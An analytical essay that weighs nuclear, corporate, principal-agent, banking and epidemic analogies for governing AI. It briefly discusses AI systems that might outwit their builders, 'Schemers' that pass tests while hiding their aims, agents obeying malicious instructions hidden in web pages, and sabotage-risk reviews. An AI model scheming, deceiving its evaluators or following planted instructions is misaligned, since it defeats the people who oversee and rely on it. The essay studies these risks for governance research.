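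Sastry and colleagues qualify the nuclear comparison by pointing out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also say that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who gets the weights can run the model without repeating the training and can copy it as often as they like, whereas stolen uranium can't be copied.

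The amount of material needed for a bomb barely changes over time. For decades the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough to make one. But the amount of computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year.

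The table shows what that rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The number of chips is for a 90-day training run in which each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about what a good AI chip of 2023 achieves in practice.

| | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Uranium-235 for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 25 kg |
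| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 25 kg |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 25 kg |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 25 kg |

A cluster of 32,000 chips needs a large industrial site and a large power supply, while 150 chips fit in an ordinary server room. The rate of efficiency gains may well change, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, the number of chips needed for the same capability would fall from 32,000 to about 3,600 after two years and 1,200 after three. Newer chips would lower these numbers further.

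Controlling chips can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. If everyone has access to the same algorithms, limiting a country to one tenth of the computation it needs delays it by about 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, and limiting it to one hundredth delays it by about 2.6 years. (The delay in years is the logarithm of the shortfall divided by the logarithm of six.) This could still be very useful, since two years might be long enough to fix security flaws before attackers get a model that can exploit them. But it is a much weaker result than keeping most countries without a bomb for half a century.

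Rules with a fixed threshold have the same problem. Suppose a rule covers only training runs above 10^26 operations. At the sixfold rate, a developer a year from now could use about a sixth of the computation to match a model that is just over the threshold today, and the rule would not cover that training run.

Tracking a company's whole stock of chips might work better than tracking single training runs. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, so limiting a company's total number of chips might slow those efficiency gains. The size of any such effect depends on how AI research works, which a comparison with uranium doesn't help us judge.

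### What inspectors could see

In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic that inspectors could check whether states keep an AI agreement. He argued that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if the agreement covers things like chips and people develop the methods and institutions early.

Fujimoto and Benz describe a hard problem that nuclear inspectors solved under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from the outside but had different warheads, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. They point out that such methods depend on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm. No equivalent measurement shows whether an AI model will turn out to be harmful.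 Some researchers are trying to understand models by studying their inner workings, but experts don't yet agree on what the results prove.

Baker's argument still holds despite this objection if inspectors only have to count chips and check what they are used for, but it fails for an agreement that bans dangerous capabilities directly, because enforcing that ban would require the missing measurement.

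*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement about chips in more detail. In this hypothetical agreement, the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Data centers keep tamper-evident records of how their chips are used, and a joint office compares the records with lists of who owns which chips. Each side would have warning of what the other is doing and both could continue training, so they would give up less than under a cap.

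Daley's main worry is that information that would reassure a rival can also help it. His example is the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on each other's soil, which would also give the visitors a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could live with, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

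For AI, Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. Better tools for analyzing data-center records would catch more violations, but they would also reveal more about how a rival trains its models. If the parties hide more to protect their secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Because the cost of training is falling, the parties would also have to lower the threshold every year to keep catching the same capability, which would bring in more sites and expose more secrets.

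Daley calls his use of the comparison "methodological, not strategic", which is a good distinction. The trade-off between reassurance and secrecy arises whenever rivals inspect each other, including when they inspect AI. He does not assume that the United States and China want restraint for the same reasons as the Cold War superpowers. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that it was vulnerable to the other. If a lead in AI could become a permanent monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept similar vulnerability.

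### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The history of nuclear institutions raises the same question about motives. In a 2021 paper on the Baruch Plan, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the first attempts to create these institutions. According to Hatz's summary, governments between 1944 and 1951 took seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international body that would control the raw materials and carry out all the dangerous work itself. The Baruch Plan was developed from that report.

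Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political maneuvering. The Soviet Union's suspicion that the plan would lock in an American advantage was one important cause among several, so a fairer plan might have failed too. That makes it hard to draw a single lesson for AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against generalizing from one case.

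The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shows that a shock can make ambitious proposals for controlling a technology respectable for a few years. In that case, nobody disputed what had destroyed the cities. A harmful AI incident may not have the same effect, because it could easily leave people arguing about whether the model, its user or a careless company was to blame.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, did much better. Five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them, accepted inspections, and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose study Hatz covers, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping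 the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

This seems right for the two superpowers, but it doesn't explain why most other countries signed. Some relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and many had no realistic prospect of getting a bomb and lost little by giving it up. They would lose much more by giving up advanced AI, which their hospitals, banks and factories could use. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its case on this difference, arguing that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the nuclear comparison overemphasizes weapons and raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models.

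Some proposals try to address the problem by offering more in return. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager have suggested an "NPT+", which would limit how many actors have the most advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modeled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, would also share benefits, while its members restricted chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Both would divide the world into countries that have the most advanced AI and countries that depend on them, which is also an old complaint about the NPT. Whether they could work depends on how much of the benefit the dependent countries could count on receiving, and nuclear history isn't very encouraging about that.

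### An IAEA for AI

The best-known institutional proposal is an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have backed the idea. Altman has also suggested a quite different body, modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants in the United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

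The nuclear expert Ankit Panda complains, in a piece written with James McKeon, that debates about an AI agency often mix up two kinds of inspection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's inspections from those used in arms control. The IAEA looks inside a single country to make sure that its civilian nuclear program stays civilian. The agency's main task is to notice in time if anyone diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms control inspectors check whether states are keeping their promises to each other, such as a limit on missiles. Their methods include visits to missile sites and a worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

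IAEA inspections depend on a physical difference between civilian and military use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent, so an inspector who finds 90 percent uranium at a power plant knows that something is wrong. But the same training run may make an AI model better at designing both vaccines and pathogens, with no diversion of material for an inspector to detect. An AI agency could check a company's chips against its declarations, but it could not tell from the chips what the company intended. This difference is critical for the IAEA model and would remain even if every government cooperated fully.

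Instead of that difference, the second kind of inspection needs a promise precise enough to check, such as the declaration of training runs that Daley describes. So someone who wants an "IAEA for AI" may really want an arms control treaty, which requires two rivals willing to sign it.

Neither kind of inspector can force a country to comply. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Panda and McKeon conclude that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same with AI. They still want the technical work to go ahead, so that methods are ready if governments change their minds.

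### Hatz's review and the critics of 2026

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against objections of this kind by pointing to its less demanding uses, as a source of concepts, warnings and a wider range of options. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and sorted the 43 she found into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country.

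Her selection has a bias that she doesn't discuss. She left out works that make no recommendations for AI governance, and works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory. Both rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they favor authors who had already found a lesson worth applying to AI. Readers can therefore learn from the 43 works how people use the comparison, but can't tell how often it helps.

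The concepts also need more care than she suggests. She offers MAIM as an example of how a nuclear idea can be adapted to different conditions. The term provides a precise way to talk about sabotage, and comparing it with MAD shows exactly where the two differ. But it also suggests, as MAD does, a stability that MAIM's mechanism doesn't support. Her claim about the range of options is the safest of the three. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that serious officials once considered giving an international body a monopoly over a dangerous technology, and that remains true however different AI may be.

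Several writers criticized the comparison in 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) said that the American and Chinese government statements on AI of July 2025 both made a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons. The institute is right that AI is much more than that. But it then relies on weapons treaties for its own argument, predicting that China would evade AI regulations as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union evaded arms control. The prediction may be correct, but that depends on China's motives and on how easily inspectors could detect violations.

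Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow in nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, made the fullest case against the analogy in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Gibbons quotes their point that nothing in the nuclear world compares with releasing a capability to the public that anyone can use and improve. This objection is stronger than the familiar one that AI is software, because it identifies the step at which nuclear controls would stop working. The NPT tries to prevent more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while a company that publishes a model makes it available to as many people as possible, often for good commercial reasons.

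The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Panda considers verification one of the areas where the troubled analogy gives useful guidance. In March 2026 he also wrote a background paper for a meeting of experts, organized by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), on how to apply the lessons of the nuclear age to AI. Hatz thinks discovering that a nuclear policy won't work for AI is a useful lesson. They disagree mostly about what usually happens when people hear the comparison, and neither has measured that.

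The podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) and Hatz's review both point toward domestic regulation. LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Hatz's review covers four problem areas, and the works on domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic. They draw on nuclear power and other risky industries, and they recommend an independent regulator with technical expertise, reports on accidents and near misses, and rules on who pays for a disaster. Nuclear liability law, for instance, often makes a plant's operator responsible for the damage, caps what it owes, and requires it to carry insurance.

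These measures transfer more easily because they depend on facts that hold for many industries. A regulator can order a company to report accidents whether it runs a reactor or a chatbot, and engineers learn from near misses in both. Setting the insurance premium is harder because an insurer has to estimate the chance and size of a loss, and nobody has a good way to do that for the worst AI outcomes.

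### Can nuclear history show how likely an AI catastrophe is?

Hatz's defense doesn't cover arguments about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A borrowed concept can help someone describe a possible disaster, but neither the concept nor a list of policy options is evidence that the disaster is likely. Her review concerns governance, so this isn't a flaw in it. It is a mistake, though, to treat the comparison's usefulness in policy research as support for the claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Elon Musk has gone further and said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. To defend that, he would need an estimate of each risk, and nuclear history could supply at most the estimate for nuclear weapons.

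The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The essay describes a similar chain of disruption from AI-made disinformation, polarization and fake media. This is a reasonable warning against thinking only about sudden disasters, but like the comparison with nuclear war, it is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. No model connects fake videos to the collapse of a society the way climate models connect smoke to a cooler Earth.

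The nuclear record is even less informative about loss of control. The Modern War Institute observes that nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its builders. We may learn something from eighty years without nuclear war about how leaders behave when they are afraid of each other. But a warhead has no aims of its own, so those years contain no case in which a weapon tried to get around its safeguards, and they are not evidence either way about whether AI systems will.

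## Do firms and financial markets show how AI could go wrong?

Unlike a warhead, a company has aims, at least in the sense that it keeps pursuing profit after its founders have left. This makes business an obvious source of arguments about loss of control. One argument treats corporations as superhuman agents that already exist, another applies the economic theory of hiring, and a third uses models of how bank failures spread. The three arguments depend on different mechanisms, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

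### Corporations as slow AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because their own companies already behaved this way. He argued that companies pursue market share without considering whether that is a good idea, and that the people in charge, who could consider it, are not rewarded for doing so. But Chiang was not afraid of superintelligent AI. He thought the fear mostly showed how technologists think, and that people should worry instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

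The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and a future AI could both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore the rest of what people value, but argued that this resemblance doesn't make the AI danger imaginary. Fusion power plants would work much like stars, and that is no reason to think they will never exist. Alexander is right, and if anything the resemblance slightly supports the fear, because it shows that this kind of single-minded pursuit already happens somewhere. Chiang's guess about why billionaires believe in the danger isn't evidence about whether they are wrong.

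Charlie Stross, another science fiction writer, used corporations to make predictions about AI. In a keynote at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called them "very old, very slow AIs". A company has to bring in money or it goes under, so companies with very different products end up with the same goal. AI researchers expect something similar of advanced AI, which they call instrumental convergence, because money and power are useful for almost any purpose. Stross's main example was the car. Carmakers, oil companies and road builders obtained laws and cities that suited them, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year. Governments responded with rules that made cars much safer, but regulators sometimes come from the industry they regulate, and rules often come late. For example, the European rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already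 had other ways to track people. Stross expected the law to cope even worse with true AI, although he saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming soon.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, was more cautious on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She said that a corporation consists of people but often pursues things that aren't a simple average of what they want. She still found the economy much less frightening than AI, because people understand it better and it has moved more slowly.

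The same comparison can also be reassuring. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took the usual argument for an AI catastrophe and rewrote it to be about corporations. In short, it then runs:

1. Corporations tend to pursue goals.
2. Nobody knows how to give them goals that match what people value, and even a small mismatch is likely to be disastrous.
3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they will end up in control of the future.

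Few people accept the conclusion. Corporations cause real problems, but their aims overlap with ours enough that many people are glad they exist. Grace infers that the original argument proves too much, so it must be missing something. If corporations are harmless because they consist of people, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough, she says the argument about AI has to show that AI differs in these respects. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also includes Grace's objection.

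This is a good objection to the argument as people usually state it. It doesn't show that AI is safe, and Grace considers catastrophe a reasonable concern. Concluding that AI will be about as manageable as Walmart would be a new argument by analogy, which would need its own support.

### What keeps companies in check

Both uses of the comparison start with an entity that can do more than any one person and pursues goals that nobody quite chose. They differ on what happens next, which depends on what has restrained companies so far. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists several of these restraints.

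A company acts through people who have interests of their own. Tobacco executives sold a deadly product for decades, but they would not have agreed to a plan that killed their own families. Managers can also go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, its shareholders would get most of the profit but its managers would take most of the risk, so even a ruthless manager has reason to refuse.

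Companies also think slowly. A large one can design a better airplane than any single engineer, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But adding people doesn't make anyone think faster, and a crowd may be no better than its best member on a problem that is hard to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move.

The third restraint is the law, together with competitors and governments at least as powerful as the company. The British East India Company tested this restraint severely. By the early nineteenth century it had a private army larger than Britain's own and ruled much of India. Parliament first regulated it in 1773 but didn't end its rule until 1858, after a great many Indians had died in famines and wars. Parliament did eventually bring the company under control, but this took 85 years, so the example offers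 little reassurance about controlling anything that acts faster.

An AI system may lack all three restraints. It has no employees who might refuse, and a prison sentence would not deter it. Developers already run many copies of the same model at once, and models write much faster than people do. Arbital also describes an AI that wants to kill everyone and can outwit all opposition. That part of its list describes the feared outcome, so it isn't evidence that the outcome will happen. The differences in speed and staffing mean we can't infer that AI would be manageable because corporations are, but they don't show that the AI would be hostile.

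They may also be temporary, because corporations are changing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought, and fail if they neglect the people who supply it. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labor and thought. If AI does most of the work, a company could keep its legal form and its goal while losing the employees who might have refused to go along.

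Critics reply that owners and voters would still be in charge and would have no reason to hand over power to a machine. That is a fair point about any single decision to do so. But an owner whose competitors have all automated may have little choice, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about many small steps, each of which makes sense to the person taking it. Either way, the more of a company's work AI does, the less we can infer about it from the long record of human-run companies.

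Stross warns that companies lobby governments and that regulators sometimes come from the industry they oversee. These warnings apply to AI developers without any analogy, because the developers are corporations.

### Hiring someone you can't watch

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. Trouble arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does. AI developers are in a position similar to the principal's, so they might hope to learn from economics how bad the trouble can get.

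Suppose an owner hires a manager she can't watch. The project succeeds 90 percent of the time if he works hard and 40 percent of the time if he slacks off, but he dislikes hard work as much as losing 10 in pay. The owner can pay him a bonus for success, but can't charge him for failure. He will work hard only if 0.9 × bonus − 10 is at least 0.4 × bonus, so the bonus has to be at least 20. With a bonus of 20, he receives 18 on average for work he would have done for 10. Economists call the extra 8 an agency rent, and the owner loses it because she can't watch him.

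The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which automated systems that seek influence spread through the economy until people lose control. An automated corporation, for example, might "just take the money and run". In Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that this doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures, in which agents who are hard to supervise collect rents but don't take everything.

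Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded in 2020 that findings from the principal-agent literature don't transfer easily to AI. The models rarely include an agent who is smarter than the principal, and they assume that someone enforces the contract. Small changes in their assumptions can change their results a lot. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because they leave out much of what people fear from AI.

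The manager's case shows why enforcement is important. In the first version, he could only work or slack off. Suppose he can also steal the 1,000 in the company's account, and that if he is caught he has to return it and pay a fine of another 1,000. Honest work earns him 8 after his costs, so stealing earns him more on average whenever the chance of getting caught is less than about 50 percent, and a cleverer manager is harder to catch. The owner's loss was small in the first version because the model left out theft, which is reasonable for a model of employment in a country with accountants and courts.

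Hanson is therefore right that the theory doesn't predict a catastrophe, but it doesn't rule one out. Carlier and Davidson think that extended models could still help estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might accumulate.

Cotra has proposed a comparison in which the agent is far more capable than the principal. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child, or Schemers, who behave well until they have the job. The child can judge them only by how they act, and a Schemer will pass any test the child can invent.

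The story explains well why good behavior in tests is weak evidence of good motives. It can't show how common Schemers are, because Cotra chose the applicants. Researchers who are optimistic about AI safety doubt that training produces anything like a Schemer, and some think the whole comparison treats AI too much like a person. A developer can also do things the child can't, such as retraining a model or studying its inner workings. The story succeeds as a way to convey an intuition, which is how Cotra presents it.

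Some of the theory transfers more easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) starts from the fact that contracts leave things out, because nobody can foresee every situation. A contract for a crop of peas, for example, may not specify who pays if the peas are rotten. The instructions and rewards that developers give an AI are incomplete for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps.

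They conclude that AI needs some way to draw on those unwritten terms. That advice is still sound. Language models learn from so much human writing that a current model will usually know the owner wants the vase intact. But the worker in the example also cares about keeping his job, and a model that knows the unwritten terms may have no comparable reason to follow them.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that give tasks to other AI agents. It argues that terms from recent research on scheming, such as "covert subversion", describe problems that economists had already defined. If so, AI researchers could save some work by borrowing economists' solutions. They would still have to check each one, because economists usually influence an agent by changing its pay, and it isn't clear what would count as pay for a language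 model.

### How a loss spreads between lenders

Theories of hiring concern one agent at a time, but financial crises show how trouble at one institution can make others fail. People worry that failures could spread between AI agents in a similar way.

Imagine nine lenders, each with a buffer of 2, meaning that it fails if it loses more than 2. One lender makes a bad investment. It bears the loss alone if it has no links to the others, but if all nine share losses equally, each bears a ninth. The table shows how many fail in each case.

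| Size of the loss | No links | Three separate groups of three | All nine linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 27 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

With all nine linked, a loss of 9 costs each lender 1, and they all survive. A loss of 27 costs each of them 3, and they all fail. The change comes at 18, the sum of all the buffers. The isolated lender fails in every row, but it fails alone. (Its failure is not harmless, since a lender that loses 27 with a buffer of 2 leaves 25 for its depositors and other creditors to bear.)

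Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a more general version of this in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). In their model, banks lend to each other, and a bank that takes a big enough loss can't fully repay the others. A densely linked network is the safest kind when the initial loss is small. Once the loss exceeds the spare resources of the whole system, the dense network becomes one of the most fragile, and a network with weak links between its parts does better. So even for banks, whether links are dangerous depends on how large the loss is compared with the system's spare resources.

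### From food webs to banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, Andrew Haldane, who was responsible for financial stability at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May tried to apply lessons about stability from ecology to banking. Their article, *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2011, and other scientists argued about it in print.

Ecologists had tended to believe that a complex web of species is more stable than a simple one. In 1972 May, an ecologist himself, challenged this view by showing that a large web with random links is stable only if σ√(nC) is below 1, where n is the number of species, C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link. With 100 species, a tenth of the possible links and a typical strength of 0.3, σ√(nC) is 0.95, so the web recovers from small disturbances. If the share of links doubles,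 the value rises to 1.34 and the web becomes unstable.

Bankers before the crisis had a similar faith in complexity, because they expected many links between banks to spread risk thinly. Haldane and May took the question from ecology, but they used models of bank balance sheets rather than simply putting banks into May's formula. In these models, a bank fails when its losses exceed its capital. Trouble spreads when a failed bank can't repay its loans, when banks that hold the same assets sell them at once and push the price down, and when frightened banks stop lending. Haldane and May recommended larger buffers, especially for the biggest and most connected banks. They also recommended more variety among banks, because each bank can look safer by diversifying while all of them end up holding the same assets.

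The physicist Neil Johnson responded in the same issue under the heading "Proposing policy by analogy is risky". The economist Thomas Lux, whose response appeared alongside Johnson's, thought that finance badly needed network theory. Haldane and May had conceded that today's ecosystems are the survivors of a very long selection process, while financial systems are recent.

Another, possibly more important difference is that investors, unlike species, react to news. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money market fund, held $785 million of debt from the failed bank Lehman Brothers, a little over 1 percent of its assets. The loss on that debt pushed the value of the fund's shares below the promised one dollar. Within a week, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds, many of which had lost nothing on Lehman.

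Later work with bank data also suggests that banks are more likely to fail together because the same event hits them all than because of direct links between them. In 2015 Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young found that unpaid debts between banks usually add little to the damage from the original shock, unless bankruptcy costs, a loss of confidence or something similar makes it worse.

Ecology gave Haldane and May a good question and a reason to doubt the conventional answer. Their policies still needed support from facts about banks, and some of them got it. Later in 2011, international regulators agreed that the largest banks must hold extra capital, though they had been working on that for their own reasons. Haldane and May didn't quite base their proposals for banking law on food webs alone, which Johnson's warning would have ruled out.

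### Many agents, few models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists network effects among the ways groups of AI agents could cause harm that no single agent would. Before applying the table of nine lenders to such agents, someone would have to measure at least four things.

The first is what passes along the links. The lenders in the example survive a loss of 9 because they split it, so each loses only 1. But when one agent passes a false report to eight others, all nine have the whole error, which makes it more like an infection than a debt. The finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that dense links absorb small shocks therefore applies to AI agents only when they share something that can be split, such as money or a workload. It doesn't apply to errors unless the other agents check what they receive.

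The second measurement is the size of the buffers. For an agent, a buffer might be a limit on what it can spend, a person who approves large actions, or a backup from which to restore deleted files. Engineers could test how large an error each one stops, but nobody has a common unit for them comparable to a bank's capital.

The third is the map of who depends on whom. Bank supervisors can require banks to report their largest exposures to each other. A company that uses an AI agent may not know which other agents supply its information, and no authority collects such records. The map would also have to show how well the original intent is preserved as agents pass instructions on. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* holds that agents know things that the people or agents instructing them don't, so each handover can widen the gap between what someone wanted and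 what happens. If each handover preserved the intent 95 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, ten handovers would preserve it about 60 percent of the time.

The last and probably most important question is how often agents fail together. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per day of obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If the failures are independent, one agent goes wrong about every ten days, and the company can repair the damage. If all 100 run on the same model and read the same page, they may all go wrong on the same day, about once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case there may be nobody left to repair the damage. The agents don't need to be connected to fail together. They resemble banks that all hold the same bad mortgages more than banks that fail because other banks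 haven't repaid them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so a customer who buys from two suppliers gets less protection against errors than one would expect. But errors on test questions are only a rough guide to how agents behave when handling money or running software. A better study would expose agents built on several models to the same unusual event and count how many fail at once.

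### Are METR's staff like bank examiners?

Some AI companies have also borrowed ideas from bank supervision. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The table compares what the two groups can do.

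| | Resident examiners at American banks | METR's staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they get in | Federal law requires the bank to admit them | Anthropic agreed to admit them |
| Questions | Can question bank officers under oath | Depend on the staff's cooperation |
| Orders | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove its managers | None |
| Publication | Their reports are normally confidential | Can publish; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |

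Outside reviewers who work inside an AI company are comparable to bank examiners in the information they can see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The reviewers worked from drafts and other material that the company gave them, and for many claims they had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith. Someone working inside the company can check more of those answers, just as an examiner inside a bank learns things that don't appear in its quarterly reports. METR also has an advantage over bank examiners because it is free to publish, while the public usually hears about examiners' warnings only after a bank has failed.

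The comparison fails once the visitors find a problem. Banks take examiners seriously largely because the agency behind them can punish the bank, and METR has no such agency behind it. Even examiners with that power can be too timid. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. If METR's staff found a serious danger that Anthropic refused to fix, they could publish what they knew, but they would have to rely on customers, investors or a government to act. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, which no bank can do with its examiners.

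## Does AI risk spread or grow like an epidemic?

When one AI agent passes an error to others, the error doesn't shrink the way a loss does when people share it. Infection is therefore a better comparison than debt for some faults that could spread between AI systems. People also use epidemics to explain growth that feeds on itself, and they borrow safety rules from laboratories that study dangerous germs. These uses need to be judged separately, because laboratory rules could suit an AI company even if nothing about AI spreads like a disease.

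### The basic infection model

The simplest model of an epidemic divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, or recovered and immune. In the equations given in *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, a share βSI of the population becomes infected each day and a share γI recovers. S and I are the susceptible and infected shares, β is the number of contacts per day close enough to pass on the disease, and γ is the recovery rate.

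Infections grow as long as βS is larger than γ. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each case causes an average of β/γ new ones, which is the reproduction number, R. For example, if someone infects 0.6 people a day and stays infectious for five days, they cause three new cases, so R is 3. If two thirds of the population were already immune, two of those three people would be immune on average, and each case would cause only one more. In general, an outbreak can't grow if the immune share is at least 1 − 1/R.

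| R | Immune share that prevents an outbreak | Share eventually infected if nobody is immune and nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% |

The last column is higher because an epidemic doesn't stop when it reaches the threshold. By then many people are infected, and they go on infecting others, though each round of infections is smaller than the last. *On COVID-19 Modelling* warns that the threshold is worth checking before an outbreak but is useless during one.

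The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, let people differ in age and in how many contacts they have. A quarter had half the normal number of contacts and a quarter had twice as many. With R at 3, the epidemic produced enough immunity to prevent a second wave after infecting 49 percent of people instead of 67 percent. The most sociable people tend to catch the disease early, and their immunity blocks the most transmission. Vaccinating people at random would not have this advantage. Britton, Ball and Trapman chose the contact levels arbitrarily and present the numbers as an illustration.

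### Code Red and Slammer

These disease equations can also describe the spread of computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software to infect more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002).

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted its spread with the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics without recovery:

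da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and K is the number of others that each infected machine infects per hour at the start. Growth is exponential at first and then slows, because more and more attempts hit machines that are already infected. The equation fitted the attack traffic at one site fairly well with K at 1.8. When the worm became active again on August 1, K was about 0.7. The code had not changed, so the three researchers inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines in between.

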